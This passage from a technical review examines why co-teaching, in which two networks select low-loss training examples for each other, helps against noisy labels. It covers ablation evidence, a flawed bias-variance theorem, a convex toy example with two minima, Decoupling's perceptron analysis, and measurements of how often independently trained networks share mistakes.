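In three of these four settings, a single ordinary network beat co-teaching when its training was stopped at the right time. In the fourth, co-teaching won by 13 points. Stopping early seems to be enough when a network learns the true pattern well before it memorises the errors. Stopping early helps less when the wrong labels look plausible, perhaps because the network then learns some of them along with the true pattern.

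### Which part of the gain comes from the exchange?

*How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a variant called Co-teaching+, lists the exchange of selections as one of three key factors in training with noisy labels. Testing this requires an experiment that changes only the exchange, such as comparing two networks that swap selections with two that each train on their own.

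Liu and colleagues came closest to this. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 20% pair noise, they found co-teaching more accurate than two networks trained independently. But they published only graphs, and their descriptions don't make clear whether the independent networks still dropped high-loss examples. If those networks trained on everything, co-teaching's advantage could come from selecting examples rather than exchanging them. Liu and colleagues also didn't run the comparison at 45% pair noise, where the exchange should matter most.

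Wei and colleagues kept both networks but removed the exchange. They ranked the examples by the two networks' combined loss and trained both networks on the same selection. This ranking would have selected all four clean examples in the batch of six. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the method matched co-teaching's accuracy and had higher label precision. This suggests that using both networks' losses to judge each example helps, but that swapping selections isn't the only way to do so, or the best. In the same experiment, the accuracy of both co-teaching and self-selection peaked and then declined. In a similar test in *Co-matching* (2021), co-teaching did better than self-selection, though both got worse late in training.

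Some of the gain could also come from averaging the two networks' predictions. Two networks that make different mistakes usually predict better when their outputs are averaged, even if they never interacted in training. Han and colleagues don't say whether they report one network's score, the mean of both networks' scores, or the score of the averaged predictions. Averaging the predictions would give co-teaching an advantage that has nothing to do with filtering labels.

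Two papers with some of the same authors give an idea of how large that advantage can be. In *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained two networks separately, then fine-tuned them together with co-teaching on ANIMAL-10N, a set of pictures of easily confused animals in which about 8% of the labels are wrong. A single network reached 79.4% accuracy, and the averaged predictions of the fine-tuned pair reached 82.2%.

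In a follow-up, *Compressing Features for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2022) varied the forget rate in this second stage, using networks with a modified form of dropout. A single network scored 81.0%, and the pair scored 84.1% with a forget rate of 20%. When the forget rate was 50% or more, far above the noise rate, the pair still scored 83.3%. Chen, Hu and colleagues attribute that result to averaging, not to the exchange. If they are right, averaging accounts for 2.3 of the 3.1 points gained, and the exchange and the extra training together account for the other 0.8. The exchange may contribute more on noisier data, since this dataset has few wrong labels to filter out.

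| Control | What it would show | Who has run it |
|---|---|---|
| One self-selecting network | How much comes from dropping high-loss examples | Han and colleagues, Wei and colleagues, *Co-matching* |
| Two networks that each select for themselves | How much comes from the exchange | Possibly Liu and colleagues, with 20% pair noise |
| Two networks trained on a joint selection | Whether the examples have to be swapped | Wei and colleagues, with symmetric noise |
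| Averaged predictions with and without the exchange | How much comes from averaging | Chen, Hu and colleagues, indirectly |
| One network with twice the computation | Whether the extra computation would be as useful elsewhere | None of these groups |
| Two networks with the same initialisation | Whether different starting points matter | None of these groups |

An ideal experiment would combine several of these controls and include 45% pair noise. Two self-selecting networks and two co-taught networks would start from the same pair of initialisations and see the same batches. The researchers would report the accuracy of each network and of each pair's averaged predictions.

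### A theorem about bias and variance

Chen, Hu and colleagues also tried to supply some of the missing theory. Because dropout switches off different parts of a network at each step, they treat one network as a crowd of slightly different models. They then split the network's average loss into three parts:

average loss = bias + variance + constant

Bias and variance are both Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bias is the divergence between the noisy labels and the crowd's average prediction. The variance is the average divergence between that average and each model's prediction. Low bias is usually good, but here it means the network has fitted the noisy labels, including the wrong ones. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore want the variance to make up more of the loss. A network without dropout has only one model in its crowd,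 so its variance is zero.

To include co-teaching, they multiply a network's loss on each example by the probability q(y) that its peer gives the label y. Real co-teaching either keeps an example or drops it, so this weighting is a smooth approximation. The theorem then gives conditions under which the peer lowers the bias and raises the variance. The condition for the bias is

exp q(y) ≥ the average of exp q over all classes, weighted by the crowd's average prediction.

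Suppose the peer gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" 0.2, and the crowd's average prediction is the same. The weighted average is then 2.02. The label "dog" meets the condition because exp 0.8 is 2.23, but "cat" doesn't because exp 0.2 is 1.22. The condition therefore favours labels to which the peer gives a high probability, which are also the ones small-loss selection keeps. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that co-teaching reduces overfitting to wrong labels.

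The theorem doesn't require the two networks to differ, so it doesn't explain why two should be better than one. In the example, the network and its peer made identical predictions, and "dog" still met the condition. The peer could be the network itself, so the result would apply equally to self-selection. Chen, Hu and colleagues note, however, that the condition is easier to meet when the two networks differ.

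The mathematics also has problems. The bias and variance cover every label a picture might have, but the condition can't hold for all of them unless the peer gives them all the same probability, since an average can't be lower than every number in it. The condition for the variance replaces the 1 implied above with a normalising constant. The theorem assumes this constant is at most 1, but for a finite set of classes it is at least 1, and in the example it is 0.8^0.8 + 0.2^0.2, or 1.56. Chen, Hu and colleagues also count a lower bias as a benefit of co-teaching, although they had earlier treated low bias as a sign of overfitting. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this theorem.

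### Where co-teaching ranks now

Researchers still use plain co-teaching as a baseline, but it no longer leads on most benchmarks. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 methods on web pictures of aircraft, birds and cars. Co-teaching came fifteenth, with an average accuracy of 80.4%. Ordinary training scored 61.9%, and the paper's own new method scored 87.1%. DivideMix, a more complicated method that also uses the rejected examples, scored within 0.01 points of co-teaching.

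On ANIMAL-10N, co-teaching ranked ninth out of ten methods. It scored 80.2%, against 79.4% for ordinary training and 86.2% for the best method. The gain of 0.8 points over ordinary training is unsurprising because few of the dataset's labels are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (2025) also reports a new method that beats co-teaching on Clothing1M.

Sun and colleagues took most of the results for older methods from earlier papers, so these rankings are less current than their dates suggest. For example, their CIFAR-100 figures for co-teaching are the ones Wei and colleagues published in 2020. Differences in training details between papers could explain some of the gaps.

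Ma and colleagues themselves tested ten methods and ordinary training on seven medical image datasets. Co-teaching and a newer method, DISC, had the highest average accuracy across all types of noise. But on the three datasets whose wrong labels arose naturally, by the end of training co-teaching did worse than ordinary training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| DRTiD, photographs of the retina | 46.4% | 38.3% |
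| Kaggle DR+, photographs of the retina | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 37.1% | 35.3% |

Rare classes seem to be a large part of the problem. On DRTiD, a dataset of eye images graded for diabetic eye disease, co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe of the five grades. Ma and colleagues traced a similar failure on pictures of skin lesions, where they knew which labels were wrong because they had added the noise themselves. Early in training, co-teaching dropped every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. A second network does not prevent this if the same rare examples are difficult for both networks.

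Co-teaching is also weak against wrong labels that are plausible for the picture. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degraded pictures with blur, low contrast and other distortions, then had a pool of classifiers label them. A dog in a low-contrast picture might be labelled "cat" because little more than its outline was visible. Co-teaching and DivideMix failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not on datasets with similar numbers of errors from unreliable labellers.

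## Why would a second network add nothing if training were convex?

A second network can filter out the first network's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Han and colleagues rely on different initialisations to make the two networks differ, because deep networks are "highly nonconvex" and can reach different solutions in training.

Even a shallow model can have a non-convex loss. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) analyses models that pass one weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve. In general, the squared loss of such a model is convex only if the curve is a straight line. Otherwise, training may have to start in the right region to find the right weights.

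### One valley, one selection

A strictly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere, has at most one minimum, because the point halfway between two minima would have an even lower loss. Two learners that minimise the same strictly convex loss therefore reach the same weights, wherever they start. They then give every example the same loss and select the same examples. Swapping identical selections changes nothing, so co-teaching gives the same result as one learner selecting its own examples, but takes twice the computation.

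A second learner is no more useful when a convex problem has many minima. Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ equals x₂ in every training example. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the training predictions, so the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit equally well. Two learners could end with different weights and still have the same loss on every training example.

The same is true of any model whose predictions are linear in its weights, if the loss is strictly convex in the predictions and has a minimum. If two minima gave different predictions for a training example, averaging their weights would average their predictions and give a lower loss than either minimum, which is impossible. The two learners might still disagree about new data. For an example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, one would predict 1 and the other 0. But co-teaching ranks only training examples, so it would never use that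 difference.

This argument assumes that both learners share the same data and loss. Blum and Mitchell's two classifiers used different features of each web page, so they could have learned from each other even if each one's loss had a single minimum. Co-teaching gives both networks the same features, so it needs another source of lasting differences. Dropout adds random variation, but in a convex problem it would only make both learners fluctuate around the same minimum.

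### Ten values and two valleys

The argument also depends on the loss function staying fixed during training, but selection keeps changing which examples count. In a small example invented to show the effect, a learner uses a single weight w to estimate one number from ten values. Six clean values are 0 and four wrong ones are 10. The loss on a value x is ½(w − x)² and the learning rate is 0.1, so each step moves w a tenth of the way towards the mean of the values it trains on.

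The mean of all ten values is 4, and the loss has its single minimum there. If one learner starts at 0 and another at 10, the first step takes them to 0.4 and 9.4. Each step moves both learners a tenth of the way to the mean, so the gap between them also shrinks by a tenth. After 50 steps the gap is about 0.05, and both learners are close to 4.

Now suppose a learner trains only on the six values with the lowest loss, which are the six nearest to w. If w is below 5, these are the six zeros, and the learner moves towards 0. If w is above 5, they are the four tens and two of the zeros, and the learner moves towards their mean, 6.67. The table shows the sum of the squared distances from w to the six selected values.

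| Position of w | All ten values | Six nearest values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 4 | 240 | 96 |
| 5 | 250 | 150 |
| 6.67 | 311 | 133 |
| 10 | 600 | 200 |

The loss over all ten values has one minimum, at 4, but the loss over the six nearest has two, at 0 and 6.67, with a peak between them at 5. The loss on each value is still convex, so the second minimum comes entirely from selecting the six nearest.

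A single learner at 6.67 stays there, because the examples it selects have a mean of exactly 6.67. But suppose learner A starts at 0, learner B starts at 6.67, and they swap selections as in co-teaching.

| Step | A | B | A's selection, used by B | B's selection, used by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.67 | six zeros | four tens, two zeros |
| 1 | 0.67 | 6.00 | six zeros | four tens, two zeros |
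| 2 | 1.27 | 5.40 | six zeros | four tens, two zeros |
| 3 | 1.81 | 4.86 | six zeros | six zeros |

After three steps B has crossed the ridge. Both learners now select only zeros, and both go to 0. The swap brought B to the right answer, but it first moved A away from it.

Two learners that both start at 6.67 stay there, because they swap identical selections. Even learners that start at different points, such as 5.5 and 9, can make the same selection and both end at 6.67. Two learners can help each other only if they start on opposite sides of the ridge.

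Even then, the swap can do harm. If A starts at 4 and B at 10, they reach 5.09 and 5.90 after five steps. Both are now above the ridge, so both end at 6.67, although A would have reached 0 on its own. If one starts at a < 5 and the other at b > 5, both reach 0 roughly when 3a + b < 20.

If starting points are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a lone learner reaches 0 half the time and a swapping pair about two-thirds of the time. If the program instead trains two learners separately and keeps whichever ends with the lower loss on its own selection, the one it keeps reaches 0 three-quarters of the time, because this method fails only if both start above 5. Comparing losses would be less reliable with deep networks, because a network can reach a low loss on wrong labels by memorising them.

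### Trimmed loss

Statisticians call the quantity in the "six nearest" column a trimmed loss. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, describe the ideal procedure as searching jointly over the weights and all subsets of a given size for the lowest total loss. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) notes that an exact solution takes exponentially many steps even for linear regression. A batch of 128 examples has about 2.4 × 10³⁷ subsets of 64.

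Programs therefore alternate between selecting the lowest-loss examples and training on them, which is self-selection and can end in the wrong minimum. *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) proves that self-paced learning converges to a critical point of its hidden, capped loss. But a critical point is any place where the slope is zero, so 6.67 and 0 are both critical points. Meng and colleagues likewise warn that such losses can trap training in a poor minimum, though they expect raising the threshold gradually to help avoid some of them. The standard remedy in statistics is to start from many different points. The trimmed-regression program in the software package *RobPy* (2024) starts from many random subsets and keeps the result with the lowest trimmed loss.

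*Choosing the Sample with Lowest Loss makes SGD Robust* (Shah, Wu and Sanghavi, 2020) comes closest to the ten-value example. At each step, its method draws k examples at random and trains only on the one with the lowest loss. The paper shows that the average step follows the slope of a different loss, which can be non-convex even if every individual loss is convex and no example is wrong. Without wrong examples or other noise, the average step is still zero only at the right answer, but wrong examples can create many other such points.

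Shah and colleagues also analyse a learner with one weight that starts exactly where the wrong examples are. It is sure to escape if the probability of picking a wrong example always stays below

1/(1 + κ√κ),

where κ is the steepest curvature of any individual loss divided by the shallowest. In the ten-value example all the losses have the same curvature, so κ is 1 and the limit is one half. With k = 2, a learner near 10 picks a ten unless both draws are zeros, so the probability is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. This is over the limit, and on average the learner comes to rest at 6.4.

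Stricter selection helps a learner that is already close to the right answer and hurts one that isn't. Raising k from 2 to 3 moves the resting point near the clean values from 1.6 to 0.64, but moves the one near the wrong values from 6.4 to 7.84.

Shah and colleagues tested a version for neural networks that kept 60% of each batch, on data with 40% pair noise. It raised accuracy from 72.0% to 94.2% on a small subset of MNIST, but only from 52.4% to 53.6% on CIFAR-10. The small gain on CIFAR-10 would be expected if a single network often settled in a wrong local minimum, but the experiment doesn't show that this was the cause.

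### When the second valley disappears

With few enough wrong values, a single learner finds the right answer from any starting point. Yuan and Liang (2020), in *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming*, study almost the same procedure on values that share a true mean, though some are much noisier than others. Each round keeps a share α of the values and moves straight to their mean. This multiplies the distance to the true mean by at most 2(1 − α)/α, apart from an error that depends on the noise in the better values. The factor is 1/2 when α is 4/5, and below 1 whenever α is above 2/3.

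The ten-value example has the same limit. If a share α of the values is clean and the learner keeps that share, the wrong resting point is at 10(1 − α)/α. It exists only if it lies above the ridge at 5, so α must be below 2/3. With eight zeros and two tens, for instance, a learner at 10 selects both tens and six zeros. It moves toward their mean of 2.5, crosses the ridge on the way, and ends at 0, so a second learner would add nothing, wherever it started.

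The second valley also depends on the wrong values agreeing with one another. Suppose the four wrong values are −20, −10, 10 and 20 instead of all being 10. A learner at 20 selects 20, 10 and four zeros, whose mean is 5. Once it is below 10, it selects 10 and five zeros, whose mean is 1.67. Once it is below 5, it selects only zeros and moves to 0. A learner that starts on the negative side also ends at 0, by symmetry.

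Symmetric noise resembles these scattered values, and pair noise resembles the four tens. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the second network likewise helped more under pair noise on all three datasets. One-number examples can't prove that the cause is the same, but they suggest why a second network should help most when the wrong labels form a pattern.

Shen and Sanghavi proved something similar for linear regression on data that mix several patterns. Their alternating procedure converges to one of the patterns if it starts sufficiently closer to that pattern than to the others and keeps a smaller share of the data than that pattern makes up. The starting point therefore determines which pattern the procedure learns, even though ordinary linear regression is convex.

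Shen and Sanghavi give a deep network new random weights before each round of training, to make it less likely to get stuck. This wouldn't help in the ten-value example, because the values selected at 6.67 have a mean of 6.67, so training on them returns to 6.67 from any starting point. A deep network might reach a different minimum on the same selection and then select differently. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong in a pair-like pattern, their single network reached 81.0% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for ordinary training.

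Whether a second network can add anything therefore depends on whether the whole procedure, including the selection, is non-convex. A convex model that selects its own data can have several points where training settles, and selection can even drive two learners apart. In the ten-value example, learners at 4.9 and 5.1 that each select for themselves move to 4.41 and 5.26 in one step, which more than quadruples the gap between them. Ordinary gradient steps on a smooth convex loss never drive learners apart if the steps are small enough. *Dangerous Liaisons of Convex Learning and Non-Affine Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which trimming gradients, a related kind of selection, destroys the property that guarantees this.

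### How different do the learners have to be?

Even with a non-convex loss, training from different starting points can lead to the same minimum. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, trained a regression model with 200 weights, using a non-convex loss that limits the influence of outliers. They ran gradient descent from 30 random starts on each of 30 datasets. Nearly all the starts led to the same minimum when there were enough examples per weight, but they led to very different minima when the number fell below a threshold. Deep networks often have far more weights than training examples, which suggests that their starting points matter. This is a guess, because the paper's theory covers only models that depend on a single weighted sum of the inputs.

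Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, calculated how much disagreement is enough for co-training, where two classifiers label data for each other. They note that without any disagreement, the process becomes one classifier teaching itself. Their bound guarantees that a classifier improves in the first round if its rate of disagreement with its peer is greater than the peer's error rate plus half its own initial error rate.

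Suppose each classifier is wrong on 20% of examples in a two-class problem. The bound then guarantees improvement only if they disagree on more than 30% of examples. They disagree on 32% if their mistakes are independent, which is just enough, but on only 20% if they share half their mistakes. Wang and Zhou also prove that the disagreement and error rates eventually level off, after which the classifiers stop improving. These results concern unlabelled data, so they apply to co-teaching only by analogy.

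Sun, Xing and colleagues (2020) looked for the effect in real networks in *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels*. They wrote that the reason for co-teaching's advantage over self-selection was "not well studied". On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise, they measured the part of each network's gradient that came from mislabelled examples. It was smaller and built up more slowly with co-teaching than with self-selection. They attribute this to disagreement making the networks' wrong gradients more varied. But a network that selects fewer wrong labels for any reason would also have smaller gradients from them.

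The same experiments also measure the gain under pair noise. The only other measurement comes from Han and colleagues' five runs. The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10.

| Noise | Method | Test accuracy | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 45% | Self-selection | 56.1% | 68.1% |
| Pair 45% | Co-teaching | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Symmetric 50% | Self-selection | 70.9% | 84.2% |
| Symmetric 50% | Co-teaching | 73.5% | 84.0% |

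The gain under pair noise was 16.7 points, slightly more than the original 14.5. The scores are for one network, so the gain doesn't come from averaging two networks' predictions. Label precision rose by 11 points under pair noise but not under symmetric noise, which again suggests that self-selection goes wrong mainly when the errors form a pattern. But a swap can only help if at least one network ranks the examples well, and on CIFAR-100 with 45% pair noise, co-teaching gained less than two points.

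### Updating only on disagreement

Han and colleagues took the idea of training two networks with different initialisations from Malach and Shalev-Shwartz. The earlier method, which later papers call Decoupling, uses the differences between the networks more directly. Both networks predict a class for every example in a batch, then train on all the examples where their predictions differ, using the given labels. The method ignores the size of the loss when choosing examples, and the networks don't swap examples.

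Decoupling is meant to stop wrong labels from causing most of the updates late in training. Its two networks update only when they disagree, whatever the label is, so they make fewer updates as they improve and disagree less often.

Two identical networks never disagree, so they never update at all. Co-teaching would at least fall back on self-selection.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz analyse the method for perceptrons, a simple kind of linear classifier. A perceptron predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the weighted sum of the inputs. To update on an example x with label y, it adds yx to its weights. They assume that the inputs have length at most 1 and that some ideal weights w* classify every example correctly, with |⟨w*, x⟩| ≥ 1. Noise then flips each label with probability μ < 1/2.

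Both perceptrons update on the same examples and add the same vector, so the difference between their weights never changes. In the ten-value example, the gap shrank because each step was proportional to the distance from the mean, whereas the size of a perceptron's step doesn't depend on how far its weights are from a solution. Even two linear learners can therefore stay different under some training rules.

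They still come to agree on most examples. When they disagree, one score is positive and the other negative, so both lie within a fixed distance of zero. As the weights grow in the right direction, fewer examples have scores that small.

**The number of updates.** If K is the length of the longer initial weight vector, the expected number of updates is at most

3(4K + 1)‖w*‖² / (1 − 2μ)².

The proof compares how fast the weights move towards w* with how fast they grow. A correctly labelled example increases ⟨w, w*⟩ by at least 1, and a wrong label reverses the increase. Because the decision to update does not depend on the label, only a fraction μ of the updates use wrong labels, so the average increase is at least 1 − 2μ. After T updates, ⟨w, w*⟩ has therefore grown at least in proportion to T.

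The length of the weights grows more slowly than their progress towards w*. When the perceptrons disagree, one of them contradicts the given label, and its squared length increases by at most 1. The other's squared length can increase by more, but only by an amount that depends on the constant difference between them. After T updates, the length is at most proportional to √T. Progress towards w* can't exceed the length of w times the length of w*, so T is bounded. With 20% label noise, the bound on T is 2.8 times larger than with clean labels, and with 40% noise it is 25 times larger.

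The two perceptrons stop updating when they agree, but they can agree on a wrong answer. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz construct a case in which each input has a single active feature, so one weight decides each answer. If both perceptrons start with random weights, both have the wrong sign for a given feature with probability ¼. They then never disagree about that feature, so they never correct those weights. With enough features, at least an eighth of the final answers are almost certainly wrong, even if every label is right, and 185 features are enough for 99% certainty.

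The result is much better if both perceptrons first train normally on the noisy data. In the same constructed case, each weight moves between −1, 0 and 1 as labels arrive during this warm-up. If the right value is 1, a weight is at 0 with a probability of about μ. The pair can fail, for example, if both weights are at 0 when a flipped label arrives, which has a probability of about μ · μ · μ. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that the error is likely to be at least of the order of μ³, or about one in a thousand with 10% noise. This calculation treats the two weights as independent, so the perceptrons have to see different examples during the warm-up. If both started at zero and saw the same examples, they would be identical and would never update afterwards.

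Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested deep networks on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, using gender labels that an online service had guessed from names. They trained two networks normally for 5,000 batches, then for another 25,000 only on examples where the two disagreed. The noisier training set included uncertain guesses and labelled everyone with an unrecognised name as male. The cleaner set included only guesses with at least 90% confidence. They tested the networks on people whose labels were rated as certain. The table gives the average of the accuracies for men and women.

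| Training set | Method | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier | Ordinary | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| Noisier | Decoupling, first network | 93.6% | 92.2% |
| Cleaner | Ordinary | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Cleaner | Decoupling, first network | 94.5% | 93.7% |

As with co-teaching, much of Decoupling's gain came from losing less accuracy late in training. On the noisier set, ordinary training ended with 83.3% accuracy on women, against 89.7% for Decoupling. The ordinary network had probably memorised some of the women labelled as men.

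Decoupling did much worse with heavy artificial noise. Sun, Xing and colleagues found that it scored 45.5% on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, below the 48.5% of ordinary training. Only 40.5% of the examples it selected had correct labels, compared with half of the full dataset.

The theorem assumes that a label is no more likely to be wrong when the perceptrons disagree. That holds if every example is new, but these networks trained on the same pictures for up to 200 epochs. Once one network has memorised a picture's wrong label and the other hasn't, they disagree on that picture, so Decoupling trains both on it. Co-teaching+ later added small-loss selection to the disagreement rule.

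## Do different starting points lead to different mistakes?

The usual explanation for co-teaching is that different initialisations lead two networks to different local optima. This could mean that they differ in their weights, their predictions, or which wrong labels they accept. A network can filter out its peer's mistakes only if the two accept different wrong labels, and different weights don't guarantee that.

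### Distant weights can give the same predictions

Suppose a small network has two hidden units, which are values it computes on the way to the class scores. Unit 1 responds to pointed ears, unit 2 responds to whiskers, and the score for "cat" is 2 × unit 1 + 3 × unit 2. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so unit 1 responds to whiskers and unit 2 to pointed ears, and its "cat" score is 3 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2. The two networks have different weights but give every picture the same "cat" score.

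*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) describes this permutation symmetry in general. A network with one hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each unit separately. If P is a matrix that reorders the units, replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, so a network with three such layers has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions of every solution.

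A co-teaching peer of this kind would add nothing, however far away its weights were.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) reports that the weight vectors of two networks trained from different initialisations are almost at right angles to each other. This is weak evidence that the networks have learned different things, because two random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always almost at right angles.

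Hills in the loss landscape can mislead in the same way. Averaging the weights of the two cat networks gives a network whose units each respond half to ears and half to whiskers. It can't weight the two features differently, so its loss may be high even though the original networks behave identically. Researchers measure this rise in loss as a barrier. For two networks with weights Θ_A and Θ_B and similar losses, it is

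max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) − ½(L(Θ_A) + L(Θ_B)).

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks separately, reordered the units of one to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the barrier again. It disappeared on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it disappeared for very wide networks but not for ones of ordinary width. On ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it shrank by 67%. They argue that the landscape often contains nearly a single valley, repeated once for every ordering of the units. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, so the result depends on which solutions gradient descent tends to find. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) extends the matching to networks that send each input through only some of their parts, and notes that low-loss connections become easier as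 networks get wider and harder as they get deeper.

The weights can also change in ways other than reordering without changing the predictions. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that real inputs vary in far fewer directions than they could. If neighbouring pixels nearly always match, a unit can use one in place of the other. Two units with different weights may therefore give almost the same output on every real picture, and differ only on pictures that never occur. According to Bürgin and colleagues, separately trained networks often learn essentially the same features in a different order.

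### How often two trained networks disagree

Two networks can make different predictions even when no loss barrier separates them. Fort and colleagues built a curved path of low loss between two networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predictions changed. *Flat oceans* (2026) also finds that networks with low loss can differ considerably in their outputs. It finds that networks that branch from a shared, partly trained network stay closer in their outputs than networks trained separately, especially if they branch late.

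Finding out whether two co-taught networks make different mistakes requires comparing their predictions directly. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes different random seeds as leading to distinct solutions separated by high-loss barriers, but such barriers can separate networks that make the same predictions and be absent between networks that make different ones.

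Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, did this by training each network ten times with different initialisations, batches and random changes to the pictures. They then counted how often two runs predicted different classes for the same test picture. Fort and colleagues give a formula for how often this would happen if the errors were independent. With accuracy a and C classes, it is

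2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² · (C − 2)/(C − 1).

The first term covers pictures that exactly one network gets right, and the second covers pictures that both get wrong but label differently. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the figures Bhojanapalli and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Actual disagreement | Disagreement if errors were independent | Share of one network's errors that the other gets right |
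|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 11.7% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 46.3% | 31% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 42.2% | 19% |

If the two networks' errors were independent, the last column would equal the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, the second network would correctly classify 94% of the images the first one gets wrong, but it correctly classifies only 41%. The two networks share most of their mistakes, and on ImageNet they share about four-fifths.

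On the two CIFAR datasets, a pair of networks disagrees almost exactly as often as a single network is wrong. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that this happens on average if the networks are well calibrated as a group, meaning that a class chosen by 70% of them is right 70% of the time. The true label then behaves like the prediction of one more network. On ImageNet, the networks disagree on only 15.2% of pictures but are wrong on 24%, so they agree on wrong answers more often than this rule predicts.

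Two networks can disagree and still be equally good. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of networks, trained from different seeds, whose accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set differed by more than one percentage point, but concluded that the better-scoring network would not be more accurate on new pictures. So neither network in a co-teaching pair is likely to be the better teacher just because of its seed.

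### How much of the difference comes from the start?

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also tested which sources of randomness matter, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Runs on an ordinary processor disagreed on 8.0% of test pictures when they shared neither initialisation nor batches. The figure was 7.9% when they shared only the batches and 5.7% when they shared only the initialisation. Runs that shared both never disagreed.

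Co-teaching networks see the same batches in the same order, so they are closest to the 7.9% case. Sharing batches seems to reduce their variety very little. Fort and colleagues also found that initialisation matters more than batch order.

However, hardware and dropout can also create variety. On graphics processors, which researchers normally use for training, runs with the same initialisation and batches still disagreed on 3.7% of pictures. These processors don't always round numbers in the same way, and the tiny differences made the weights diverge within 100 steps, or about a quarter of an epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Two co-teaching networks with identical starting weights would therefore probably drift apart, and dropout would separate them further.

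All these measurements use test pictures with correct labels. They show how networks differ in what they have learned, but co-teaching also needs the networks to differ in which wrong labels they memorise.

### Ten networks and the same wrong labels

Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, trained ten networks separately on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise. After each epoch they counted, for every training example, how many of the ten predicted the label it had been given.

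For clean examples, the count was usually close to zero or ten. If one network had learned a clean example, the others generally had too. For mislabelled examples, the counts were spread out and close to binomially distributed, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. The networks were memorising wrong labels roughly independently of one another.

Suppose each of the ten networks has memorised 30% of the wrong labels. If they had all memorised the same ones, 30% of the wrong labels would be memorised by all ten networks and 70% by none. If each network memorised labels independently, about 70% of the wrong labels would be memorised by two, three or four networks, and almost none by all ten.

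This is the best evidence that different training runs produce the kind of variety co-teaching needs. But the networks were trained separately, so it doesn't show that this variety lasts once networks train on each other's selections.

Shwartz and colleagues also prove that, in linear regression, if several models start from random weights and all begin to overfit, they agree less. But they assume that training has gone on long enough for the starting weights to have almost no effect. By then the models are nearly identical and hardly disagree, so the experiments are much more informative.

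They used the finding to build a filter called DisagreeNet. For each example, it calculates the share of networks that predict the given label at each epoch, then averages that share over all epochs. Examples that every network learns early score high, and those that the networks learn late or at different times score low. DisagreeNet then splits the scores into two groups and treats the lower group as mislabelled. The table shows its F1 score with different numbers of networks. F1 combines the share of wrong labels it finds with the share of labels it flags that are wrong, and a perfect score is 1. Pair noise in the table is what they call asymmetric noise.

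| Dataset and noise | One network | Two networks | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 10% | 0.605 | 0.770 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10, pair 40% | 0.739 | 0.795 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 10% | 0.225 | 0.855 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 0.890 | 0.917 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100, pair 40% | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.620 |

Extra networks help only when a single network makes many mistakes and the others make different ones. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, a single network already does so well that a second adds nothing. On CIFAR-100 with 40% pair noise, a single network does badly, but adding nine more barely helps.

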